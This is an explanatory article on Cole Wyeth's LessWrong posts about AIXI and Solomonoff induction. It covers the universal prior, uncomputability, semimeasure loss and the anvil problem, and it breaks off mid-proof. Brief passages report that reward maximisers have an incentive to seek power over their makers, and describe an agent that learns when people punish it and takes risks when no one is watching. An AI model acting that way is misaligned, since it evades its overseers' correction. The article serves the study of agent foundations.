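# Cole Wyeth's writing on AIXI and Solomonoff induction for alignment researchers

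## What Wyeth set out to explain, and the theory a reader needs first

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define the best possible behavior for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its world. No computer can run it. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their makers intend, mostly know AIXI as a reference point. The *AIXI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion, compares it to a perfect rolling sphere, which is unrealistic but hard to do without. Since 2024, Cole Wyeth has argued there that the model deserves more attention and has explained the theory behind it.

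Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, where Ming Li supervises him and Hutter advises him. In academic papers he tries to make only central claims that he will still stand by in ten years, which usually means theorems with proofs and some cautious speculation around them. He writes posts hoping to change his own mind in the process, and labels them with how confident he still is at the end. He often changes his mind again after readers respond, so a post reflects his views when he wrote it, and several now carry corrections. In mid-2025 he thought artificial general intelligence was less than 50% likely within a few years, but likely enough that getting safety research out fast mattered more to him than academic success. In July 2026 he helped start AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that works with variants of AIXI, and he has been moving from curiosity-driven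 theory towards direct safety research.

Most of the posts belong to a LessWrong sequence called *AIXI Agent foundations*. Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical account of goal-directed agents, usually with alignment in view. Wyeth argues that universal AI, the theory around AIXI, should be a central paradigm for that research. People in the field have long given informal reasons why AIXI falls short as a model of real agents, which have limited computing power and are part of the world they act on. Wyeth wants to turn those reasons into rigorous statements within the theory. He expects that many of the faults will then prove fixable or will never arise in practice.

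Wyeth wrote these posts for readers who already know AIXI. On the sequence's opening page, he says that the posts assume prior knowledge and that he will probably not write a proper introduction until his thesis requires one. The posts vary in how much they assume. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls the mixture inside AIXI "the universal lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure", explains one of those words, and tells readers they can do without the rest. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a collection of aphorisms he posted outside the sequence, begins with a warning that it does not explain the theory.

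A newcomer commented under one post in the sequence that it had taken three links to find out what AIXI referred to, and suggested adding a definition or a link near the beginning. Wyeth replied that he had meant the post for people reading the sequence, and said he would link to the sequence at the top. But the sequence page doesn't define AIXI either. It only links to introductions by other people, so a reader who follows the new link still has to click again.

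The shortest of those introductions is Thomas Larsen's *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* (2022), a post that builds up the defining formula from a two-step game. Wyeth endorses it except for what it says about objective randomness. He also links to the paper that started the subject, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is about sixty pages of terse argument, which Hutter says readers need to take slowly and partly work through with a pencil. The other two items on the list are books. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* is a research monograph. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), is for late undergraduates. It covers the background mathematics in a long chapter and gives algorithms for the reader to implement.

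Readers can also learn about the field through its research community. In *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* (August 2025), Wyeth announced a website for researchers in the area, most of which he had built. Hutter wanted more regular meetings between conferences, and mentors for students he had no room to advise. Wyeth opened the site to agent foundations and AI safety researchers, and the mathematician Boumediene Hamzi planned a reading group there on the 2024 textbook. A commenter asked why LessWrong wasn't enough, and was told that most of the wider research community comes from outside LessWrong's circle. Nearly a year later, AIXI Labs still recommended the site and its regular research meetings to anyone who wanted to follow the work casually.

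### Solomonoff induction

The theory starts with prediction alone. A source emits zeros and ones, and before each new bit a predictor has to state how probable a one is. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every program that might be producing the bits as a hypothesis and giving a program ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is the chance of typing exactly that program by flipping a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Larsen describes the weight in prose as the inverse of the length, but his formula is correct. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs sum to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities.

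For a string of bits *x*, the universal distribution *M* adds up what all the hypotheses predict:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν runs over the hypotheses, ℓ(ν) is the length of the program for ν, and ν(*x*) is the probability under ν that the sequence begins with *x*. Solomonoff induction predicts that bit *b* comes next with probability *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*). Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for zero and one can sum to slightly less than one, which makes *M* a semimeasure. *M* keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations and gives the simpler ones more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), written for readers with little mathematics, traces the first principle to Epicurus and the second to William of Occam.

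Suppose, to have numbers small enough to handle, that only two hypotheses exist. A two-bit program prints ones for ever, and a three-bit program behaves like a fair coin. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Three ones arrive. "All ones" gave that outcome probability 1, so its weight stays at 1/4. "Fair coin" gave it probability 1/8, so its weight drops to 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. The odds are now 16 to 1, which makes the probabilities 16/17 and 1/17. A further one is certain under the first hypothesis and has probability 1/2 under the second, so the prediction is

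$$\frac{16}{17}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac12=\frac{33}{34},$$

or about 97 per cent. Before any data it was 5/6, and after ten ones it would be 4097/4098. A single zero would then rule out "all ones" for good, and the prediction would go to 1/2 and stay there.

The reason the method works in general is already visible here. *M* is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can never fall below any one of them:

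$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-\ell(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

for every hypothesis μ, including the true one. Whatever bits arrive, the mixture gives them at least an eighth of the probability that the coin gives them. Take surprise as the measure of error, that is, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Over a whole sequence, however long, the total surprise under *M* exceeds the total under the true hypothesis by at most ℓ(μ) bits, which is three bits if the coin is the truth. Spread a fixed total over an endless sequence and little remains for each new prediction. This inequality drives the convergence result that Hutter takes over from Solomonoff: the universal predictions approach the true probabilities as long as the true probabilities are computable, and nobody needs to know in advance what they are.

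Program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this as one of two well-known problems with the approach; the other is that no program can compute *M*. The usual reply to the language problem is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes each weight by at most a constant factor.

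Larsen's disputed remark about randomness is that the environment is a deterministic program, and all uncertainty is "in the mind" of an agent that does not know which program it faces. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, likewise describe the hypotheses as programs that output an infinite string of bits, with no coin. A comment under Larsen's post objects that the theory can equally well mix random environments, and that AIXI does in that sense believe in objective randomness, so far as the notion has any meaning. If we replace the coin with a three-bit instruction to copy the rest of the program to the output, the program needs three more bits to print 111. Its six bits give it a weight of 1/64, the same weight the coin had left after three ones. Deterministic programs that carry their own data lead to the same mixture as random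 programs that carry none. The arithmetic therefore does not settle the dispute, and Wyeth's exception concerns how to interpret the model, not what it predicts.

### AIXI

An agent has to act as well as predict. At each step *t* it sends an action *a*<sub>t</sub> to its environment and receives a percept *e*<sub>t</sub>, made up of an observation and a number *r*<sub>t</sub>, the reward. Hutter kept Solomonoff's mixture but gave every hypothesis the actions as a free input, so that it has only the percepts to predict:

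$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The subscript 1:*m* means "from step 1 to step *m*", and the double bar separates what the environment produces from what it receives. "Chronological", in the phrase quoted earlier, means that no percept may depend on a later action. The actions come from outside every hypothesis, so AIXI is separate from its environment. Many alignment researchers regard this separation as AIXI's main defect.

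The rest is planning. Positive discount factors γ<sub>t</sub> with a finite sum make later rewards count for less, so that an endless future still has a finite value. For a future that ends at step *m*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

and for an endless one it maximises the limit of the same expression as *m* grows. Actions and percepts before step *t* stay fixed at what actually happened.

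Larsen suggests reading this from right to left. For each complete possible future, the mixture ξ gives the weight and the bracket gives the discounted reward. The last sum averages over the possible last percepts, the last maximum picks the best final action given everything up to that point, and the same two operations repeat backwards to the present. In his two-step game, with actions L and R, one final branch gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance, so it is worth 2. He picks the best final action at each of the four end points, averages again over the remaining uncertainty, and finds that starting with L is worth 4 in total, more than starting with R. His formula has a fixed last step and no discounting, which amounts to setting every γ to 1.

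The 2000 paper uses different notation for the same objects: *y* for actions, *x* for inputs, *c* for "credit" in place of reward, and AIξ for the model. Hutter first defines the best agent for a known environment μ, which he says is ordinary sequential decision theory and not new. The new step is to replace μ with the universal mixture ξ when the environment is unknown. The agent then needs no separate learning rule. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs once they contradict the history so far.

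Another made-up example shows what the nesting is for. An agent has two steps left. Waiting always gives a reward of 0.7. Pulling a lever always gives 1 under a hypothesis of weight 1/4 and always gives 0 under a hypothesis of weight 1/8, so the first pull gives 1 with probability 2/3. An agent that looked only one step ahead would wait, because 0.7 is more than the lever's expected reward of 0.67. But one pull also reveals which hypothesis is true. The agent can then pull again for 1 if the first pull gave 1, or wait for 0.7 if it gave 0, so the second step is worth 0.9 on average. If γ is the discount on the second step, pulling first is worth 0.67 + 0.9γ and waiting twice is worth 0.7 + 0.7γ. Pulling first is better whenever γ is above 1/6.

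The agent's exploration comes from planning, without a separate term for curiosity in the formula. If the two weights are swapped, however, the agent waits both times and never finds out what the lever does. A sequence predictor sees the data whatever its prior, but an agent with an unlucky prior may never collect the data that would correct it. The choice of programming language therefore matters more for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction.

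Most practical work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards, avoids that trouble by assuming it doesn't arise. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out that many leading algorithms assume an ergodic Markov decision process, which is roughly a world where the current state contains everything relevant to the future and no mistake is permanent. The theory of AIXI is meant to assume as little as possible about the environment. Hutter argued in 2000 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but conceded in the same paper that it was difficult to prove rigorously in what sense it is optimal.

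### Why no computer can run it

To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction needs the next bit from every program. A program that has run for a long time without printing one may be slow or stuck in an endless loop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. As Fallenstein and colleagues put it, the predictor must not loop even when one of its hypotheses does, so it needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program will eventually halt.

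No algorithm can calculate the predictions of *M* to arbitrary accuracy. Suppose a program could. A second program could then call it at every step and print a bit that has less than 60 per cent probability under *M*. Such a bit always exists, because zero and one cannot both be more likely than not. After *n* steps, the printed string has probability at most 0.6<sup>n</sup> under *M*, which shrinks towards zero. But the second program has some fixed length ℓ and is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so by the earlier inequality the probability of its output can never fall below 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. These two bounds contradict each other once *n* is large enough, so the first program cannot exist.

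AIXI uses the same mixture, with nested averages and maxima added. A computer can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The answers eventually settle, but there is no way to tell when they have. For this reason, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. In the original paper, Hutter also constructed a bounded version that considers only programs up to length *l* and gives each one *t* steps of computation per cycle. Its running time is on the order of *t* · 2<sup>l</sup>. Even at *l* = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs.

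### The posts

The table lists the eight posts of the sequence in Wyeth's reading order, which differs from their publication order, followed by the aphorisms. Some of the posts present joint work. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces a paper Wyeth wrote with Hutter, and *Sleeping Experts in the (reflective) Solomonoff Prior* reports his first collaboration with Chiang. Points are net reader votes on LessWrong. The counts have different dates because they come from the forum's listings for *Embedded Agency* and *AIXI*, its links between neighbouring posts, and Wyeth's author page.

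| Post | Published | Subject | Points | Comments | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* | 7 Jan 2025 | Common objections to the model, with replies | 26 | 17 | 1 May 2026 |
| *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* | 12 Sept 2024 | Research questions for the programme | 42 | 2 | 1 May 2026 |
| *Free Will and Dodging Anvils* | 29 Aug 2024 | Whether an AIXI-like agent would protect its own hardware | 39 | 12 | 22 Apr 2026 |
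| *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* | 26 May 2025 | Whether AIXI provably fails as a part of its own world | 39 | 0 | 25 May 2026 |
| *Unbounded Embedded Agency* | 20 July 2025 | An agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts | 36 | 0 | 1 May 2026 |
| *Explaining your life with self-reflective AIXI* | July 2025 | The same agent, told as the story of a human life | 16 | 0 | 25 May 2026 |
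| *Sleeping Experts* | 31 Aug 2025 | Whether the universal distribution can exploit predictors that speak only some of the time | 16 | 0 | 16 Sept 2026 |
| *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* | 24 Mar 2026 | How the theory bears on AI safety | 80 | 4 | 16 Sept 2026 |
| *Cognitive Tech* (outside the sequence) | 11 Dec 2025 | Lessons for everyday reasoning | 44 | 9 | 16 Sept 2026 |

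## Semimeasures, computability and the lessons drawn from them

Two of the posts in the table are very different in style but rest on the same two facts about the universal distribution, that its probabilities don't add up to one and that a computer can approach them but can't determine how close it is. In September 2024 Wyeth posted a list of open problems for mathematicians, who were to pick a topic they liked and then read up on it. He assumed they had Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), to hand, and asked anyone who started on a problem to tell him. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* consists of fifteen short lessons for everyday reasoning.

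### Missing probability

Suppose a predictor gives probability 1/2 to sequences that begin with 0. It gives 1/4 to those that begin with 00 and 1/8 to those that begin with 01. Any sequence that carries on after the 0 must begin in one of those two ways, yet 1/4 and 1/8 make only 3/8. The other 1/8 is missing. A semimeasure ν may have gaps like this but never an excess:

$$\nu(\epsilon)\le 1,\qquad \nu(x)\ \ge\ \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$$

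for every string *x*, where ε is the empty string. The semimeasure loss at *x* is the difference between the two sides, here 1/8 at the string 0. If the loss is zero everywhere and ν(ε) = 1, ν is an ordinary probability measure.

In the universal distribution *M*, the gaps come from programs that stop producing output. A program that prints a single 0 and then nothing more adds to *M*(0) but not to *M*(00) or *M*(01). Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify the programs that compute proper probability measures, so the others can't simply be left out.

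After seeing the 0, the predictor gives probability 1/2 to another 0 and 1/4 to a 1, leaving 1/4 unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the unassigned 1/4 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and the interaction ends. They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

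That makes the zero point of the reward scale important. For example, if one action gives a reward of 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, and another gives 0.5 now and ends the interaction, the first is better because its total is 1 rather than 0.5. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the totals become −1 and −0.5, so the second is better. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero as it survives, whatever the true chance is.

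A different approach is to rescale. Sharing out the missing quarter in proportion gives 2/3 for a 0 and 1/3 for a 1. Solomonoff's normalization does this at every step:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa)=\nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)}$$

Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the rescaled *M* is never smaller than *M*. The rescaled version therefore keeps *M*'s guarantee against every computable hypothesis. But proportional sharing is only one way to distribute the missing probability, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way.

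They propose treating the gap as ignorance. The next symbol is then 0 with a probability somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on how much of the missing quarter belongs to it. The predictor no longer specifies one probability measure but a whole set of them, called a credal set, which contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. To act on such a set, an agent needs a decision rule. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which for bounded utilities equals the lowest expected utility that any measure in the set allows:

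$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

Here *u* is the utility and Core(ν) is the credal set. By this rule, a bet that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 is worth 1/2, and a bet that pays 1 if the next symbol is 1 is worth 1/4.

The choice of reading can change what an agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>, so always choosing action 1 has value 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, and the agent prefers action 1. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst case, in which every missing step gives the lowest possible reward, 1, and the value of always choosing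 action 2 rises to 4/3. Rescaling removes the danger and raises it to 2, so the agent prefers action 2 in both of these cases.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the death and ignorance interpretations give the same values when the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst possible future then gives zero reward forever, as death does. Work on AIXI usually assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so much of the existing theory doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

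The paper also replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories, partly for safety, because an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to seek power at its makers' expense. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth announced the paper in December 2025 in *AIXI with general utility functions*, where he said he didn't imagine that a safe and useful utility function would be easy to write down, and that the paper didn't tackle that problem.

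He had explained his doubts about treating the end of a sequence as the agent's death earlier, in the informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. AIXI's hypotheses are not about the machine that runs it. A sequence is likely to end after a beginning that is simple to describe, and many such beginnings have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. Destruction also need not end the sequence, since AIXI could expect to go on receiving percepts after its hardware is gone, much as a person can imagine events after their own death. Wyeth finds it more natural to say that some of the models have stopped making predictions.

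That supports the ignorance reading but not the assumption that the worst will happen, for which Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason. A commenter replied that an agent can't optimise what it is ignorant about, so the results there will be about average, which is worse than it could have arranged. This is a good reason to expect mediocre results, but not the worst ones, which the Choquet integral assumes. Wyeth gives a more technical argument for pessimism in a footnote. Under certain conditions, a short program can copy a simple history up to some point and then produce the worst possible continuation, so the universal distribution gives that continuation significant weight. He notes that much the same argument works for the best continuation.

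### Degrees of uncomputability

A computer can estimate *M*(*x*) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> whenever a program of length ℓ prints *x*. The estimate rises towards the true value and never falls, which makes *M* lower semicomputable. For a limit computable quantity, the estimates converge to the true value but may move up or down on the way. Leike and Hutter call a program that produces such estimates an anytime algorithm in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), because we can stop it at any time and take a preliminary answer.

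The predicted probability that 0 follows *x* is the quotient *M*(*x*0)/*M*(*x*), and a quotient of two rising estimates can fall. In the earlier example, suppose the computer first finds the programs that print 00, with a total weight of 1/4. All the programs found so far that print a 0 then print another, so it estimates the probability of a second 0 at 1. Next it finds the programs that print 01, with a total weight of 1/8, and the estimate drops to 2/3. Finally, it finds the programs that print a 0 and nothing more, also with a total weight of 1/8, and the estimate drops to 1/2. In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Leike and Hutter proved that the conditional probabilities of *M* are limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

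AIXI is even harder to compute. Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. Its level Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>1</sub> contains what an ordinary computer can compute, and Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>2</sub> contains what is limit computable, or equivalently, what a computer with a halting oracle can compute. Each further level requires a halting oracle for the machines of the level below. In the open-problems list, Wyeth asks exactly where AIXI lies in the range (Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>1</sub>, Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>4</sub>], which is above the computable and no higher than the fourth level.

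Leike and Hutter found two reasons why AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no amount of computing can confirm a tie, because later estimates might still differ. The second is Hutter's "iterative" definition of value, which counts only histories that last until some horizon and then lets the horizon go to infinity. Under this definition, always choosing action 2 in the perilous environment would be worth nothing, since the interaction is certain to end eventually. A "recursive" definition counts rewards earned before the end, and lowers the upper bound from Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>4</sub> to Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>3</sub>. If we also accept a policy whose value is within some small ε of the best, ties stop mattering and the bound drops to Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>2</sub>. Wyeth has this limit-computable approximation in mind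 when he asks how AIXI would fare in the real world.

The readings of the missing probability also differ in computability. The chance that a sequence ends right after the first 0 is ν(0) − ν(00) − ν(01). Our estimates of these three terms rise as we refine them, but the estimate of the difference can fall. So the value function may not be lower semicomputable if we give finished histories their own utilities, as the death reading allows. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the worst-case value is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable. They add that this doesn't directly improve on the known approximations to AIXI.

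### Progress on the list

Wyeth has since marked his progress on the list. He calls two problems done. One was to define value functions for general utilities as integrals over a semimeasure. The other was a martingale convergence theorem for semimeasures, a counterpart of the result that a gambler's fortune settles down in the long run if the games are fair and the gambler can't go into debt. He calls three more mostly done: formalising the 2024 textbook's suggestions for handling semimeasures, defining integration itself, and showing that a continuous utility function can be rewritten as a sum of rewards. He hasn't marked any of the computability problems as done or mostly done, though he noted that he was working on one of them, a flaw in how Leike had extended the hierarchy to real-valued functions.

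*The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, posted in June 2026, links to an introduction to that subject by Wyeth and Hutter. A reader who had studied part of Hutter's monograph asked when anyone would need to place a function in this hierarchy. Wyeth answered that Solomonoff induction takes strings and returns real numbers, which are then added and multiplied to calculate value. He granted that a theory of functions on real numbers was in some sense more than this required. He wrote that the project had taken him "down some rabbit holes" and that he planned to focus more tightly on AI safety.

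Six weeks later, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* returned to the missing probability. In it, Wyeth proves that a mixture of all computable probability measures is limit computable, which Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured to be false. He developed the algorithm with Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. Nobody can list the programs that compute proper measures, so the algorithm repairs every program instead. At each stage, it runs a program for a limited time and collects the probabilities the program outputs for longer and longer strings. It stops collecting at the first output that is late or inconsistent, and a fixed rule fills in the rest. All of a sound program's outputs are eventually accepted, so the program's measure is unchanged. If a program is faulty, only finitely many of its outputs are accepted, and the rule turns it into a computable measure too.

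This is consistent with Leike and Hutter's proof that, for some universal machines, *M* is no longer limit computable once the programs that stop printing are removed. Removing a program requires knowing whether it will print forever, whereas Wyeth's method keeps the program and changes what it predicts.

The new mixture has no semimeasure loss, so there is no need to choose between interpreting the loss as death, removing it by rescaling, and treating it as ignorance. *M* can be approximated from below and the new mixture perhaps can't, but an agent needs next-symbol probabilities, which are only limit computable for both mixtures. Wyeth concludes that *M* is arguably less special as a prior than its name suggests.

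### Four aphorisms

**"A multiplicity of good explanations implies a better (ensemble) explanation."** This claim rests on the coding theorem, which links the total weight of all programs that print a string to the length of the shortest one. Suppose 1,024 programs of 30 bits each print the same string and halt. Together they weigh 2<sup>10</sup> × 2<sup>−30</sup> = 2<sup>−20</sup>, as much as a single 20-bit program. The theorem guarantees that the string has a program of at most 20 bits plus a constant that is the same for all strings. For beginnings of infinite sequences, the bound in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) also includes the bits needed to state the length.

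The constant may well exceed the ten bits saved here, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular handful of explanations. The short program may not explain much either, since the usual proof constructs it by running all programs until the string has accumulated enough weight and then assigning the string a short code. The theorem also counts trivial variants of a program separately, although a thousand rewordings of one idea shouldn't count as a thousand explanations.

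**"Prediction is close but not identical to compression."** Wyeth calls this Gács' separation, after Péter Gács, who compared two measures of a string *x*: −log *M*(*x*), which draws on all programs, and the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. The two are close, but Gács proved that the gap between them has no upper limit. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studied prediction with the shortest program alone. These predictions converge in a deterministic computable world, though possibly slowly for symbols that don't occur, but they can fail when there is noise.

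This is because program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio of two shortest-program weights can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If a biased coin lands heads with probability 2/3, no such prediction ever gets close to it. "Close" in the aphorism is therefore true of the total code length but can be badly wrong for the next symbol. Hutter doesn't suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice.

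**"Thinking longer should make you less surprised."** This lesson restates the lower semicomputability of *M*. With more computing, the estimated probability of the data seen so far never falls, so the total surprise never rises. But the surprise at a single symbol can rise, so the lesson holds for explaining a whole record and not for predicting the next symbol. In the example where the estimate fell from 1 to 1/2, the surprise at the second 0 rose from zero bits to one, while the surprise at the first 0 fell from two bits to one, so the total stayed at two.

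In *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth uses the name **"Grain of Ignorance"** for the warning that no amount of thinking can show you that you have thought enough. When a reader asked what the aphorisms referred to, he explained that *M* has some semimeasure loss at every string, because for any string some program prints it and then stops. The size of this loss isn't computable, so there is no easy way to remove it. He doubts that any one normalization is the natural choice, and usually thinks of all of them together as a credal set.

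The loss doesn't fully explain the lesson. Rescaling and the mixture of August 2026 both remove the loss, but the predictions are still only limit computable, and nothing signals that they have settled. Wyeth conceded part of this in his reply. The rule also has exceptions for particular questions. For example, anyone can prove that a program that only prints ones in a loop will never stop.

The other aphorism he explained, "Vovk's trick", is "Self-reflection permits partial models." A specialist that has no prediction of its own for the next symbol can copy the prediction of the mixture it belongs to. Its weight then stays the same whichever symbol comes next, so it needs to model only the part of the world it can predict.

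Another reader suggested looking for practical situations where some of the aphorisms give bad advice, to find where the theory stops applying to real agents. Forecasting under a deadline is a plausible candidate, since an extra hour of computing can make the forecast less accurate.

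## The anvil problem and an agent that is part of its world

None of AIXI's hypotheses can describe the agent as a computer that events in the world could break or alter, because its actions come from outside all of them. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the standard image of this problem to a comment from 15 March 2008, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its bounded version would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

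In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare the traditional picture of an agent to someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons and receives images and a score, but nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. Rob Bensinger argued against AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of the model. Xia proposes attaching a scanner to AIXI's transistors so it can learn about its own hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but would still assume that its future actions follow from its present memories, whatever happens to the chips that store them.

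Xia then suggests punishing AIXI whenever it gets close to danger. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn when people punish it, not what would destroy it. It might notice that the punishments depend on someone standing near a button, and approach the cliff edge when nobody is there. Some hypotheses stop producing percepts, but this doesn't help much. A hypothesis that fits the past and then ends has a simpler rival that fits it too and carries on, and an agent that has never been destroyed has no data linking destruction to an ending.

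Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a different example. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it takes a lot of computation, and the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects that the agent has heated up. Soares argued that AIXI could never predict that thinking harder would make it hot. Wyeth finds this example weak, because an approximation of AIXI that controls what its hardware computes would learn from experience which computations come before heat. He prefers a case where overheating makes the agent do something it did not choose. AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them, so it could not learn to expect that. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler version to him, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation flips bits in its memory.

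### Recalculating the past

Hutter has always told Wyeth that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed in an immaterial soul for centuries and mostly got along fine. Wyeth replied that people can also discover that thinking is physical, because we can infer it from seeing an electrode in the brain change behavior. They disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They turned out to be using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. The usual definition of AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward leaves this open, because what a policy would do after an action it never takes does not affect its expected reward.

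Wyeth set out both definitions in a post in August 2024. Under the obvious definition, AIXI looks at the actions that actually occurred and continues as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves show how the game responds to such moves, but they are no reason to expect the new player to make them. If radiation changes the robot's actions, it treats the changed actions as the friend's.

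The other definition ignores the recorded actions. The agent keeps its percepts and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step:

$$a^*_t=\pi\big(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent works out its first action, uses that action and the first percept to work out the second, and so on up to the present. Wyeth later named this agent hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. The recalculation makes an approximation slower by a factor of about *t*, but the agent remains limit computable.

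Suppose a robot can stay outside a radioactive room for a reward of 0, or go in and either lift or drop a barrel. Lifting the barrel gives a reward of 10, and dropping it gives −20. Inside the room, radiation flips the robot's choice 40 per cent of the time. The robot goes in ten times, always choosing to lift, but drops the barrel on four of the visits. Its total reward is 60 − 80 = −20, an average of −2 per visit.

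Under the obvious definition, the robot's history contains six lifts, each followed by a reward of 10, and four drops, each followed by a loss of 20. It correctly learns that lifting always brings a reward of 10, so it plans to lift and goes in again expecting 10. The hardened robot's history contains ten choices to lift, six followed by a reward of 10 and four by a loss of 20. It expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and stays outside. If the radiation flipped every choice, the hardened robot would learn to lift the barrel by choosing "drop".

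Wyeth's theorem generalises this. Let *f* be the probability, which may depend on the history, that action *a*′ occurs when the agent has chosen *a*, and let μ be the environment that responds to *a*′. Let μ<sub>f</sub> be the environment with this interference built in, so that it takes *a*, samples *a*′ according to *f* and passes *a*′ to μ. The theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in μ with its actions corrupted by *f*, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI whose actions reach μ<sub>f</sub> unchanged.

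The proof is short. For a given sequence of percepts, both agents choose the same actions *a*\*. Hardened AIXI does so because it ignores what became of its choices, and ordinary AIXI because nothing interferes with them before they reach μ<sub>f</sub>. In both cases, the probability of the percepts is therefore

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a^*_i,\,e_{<i})$$

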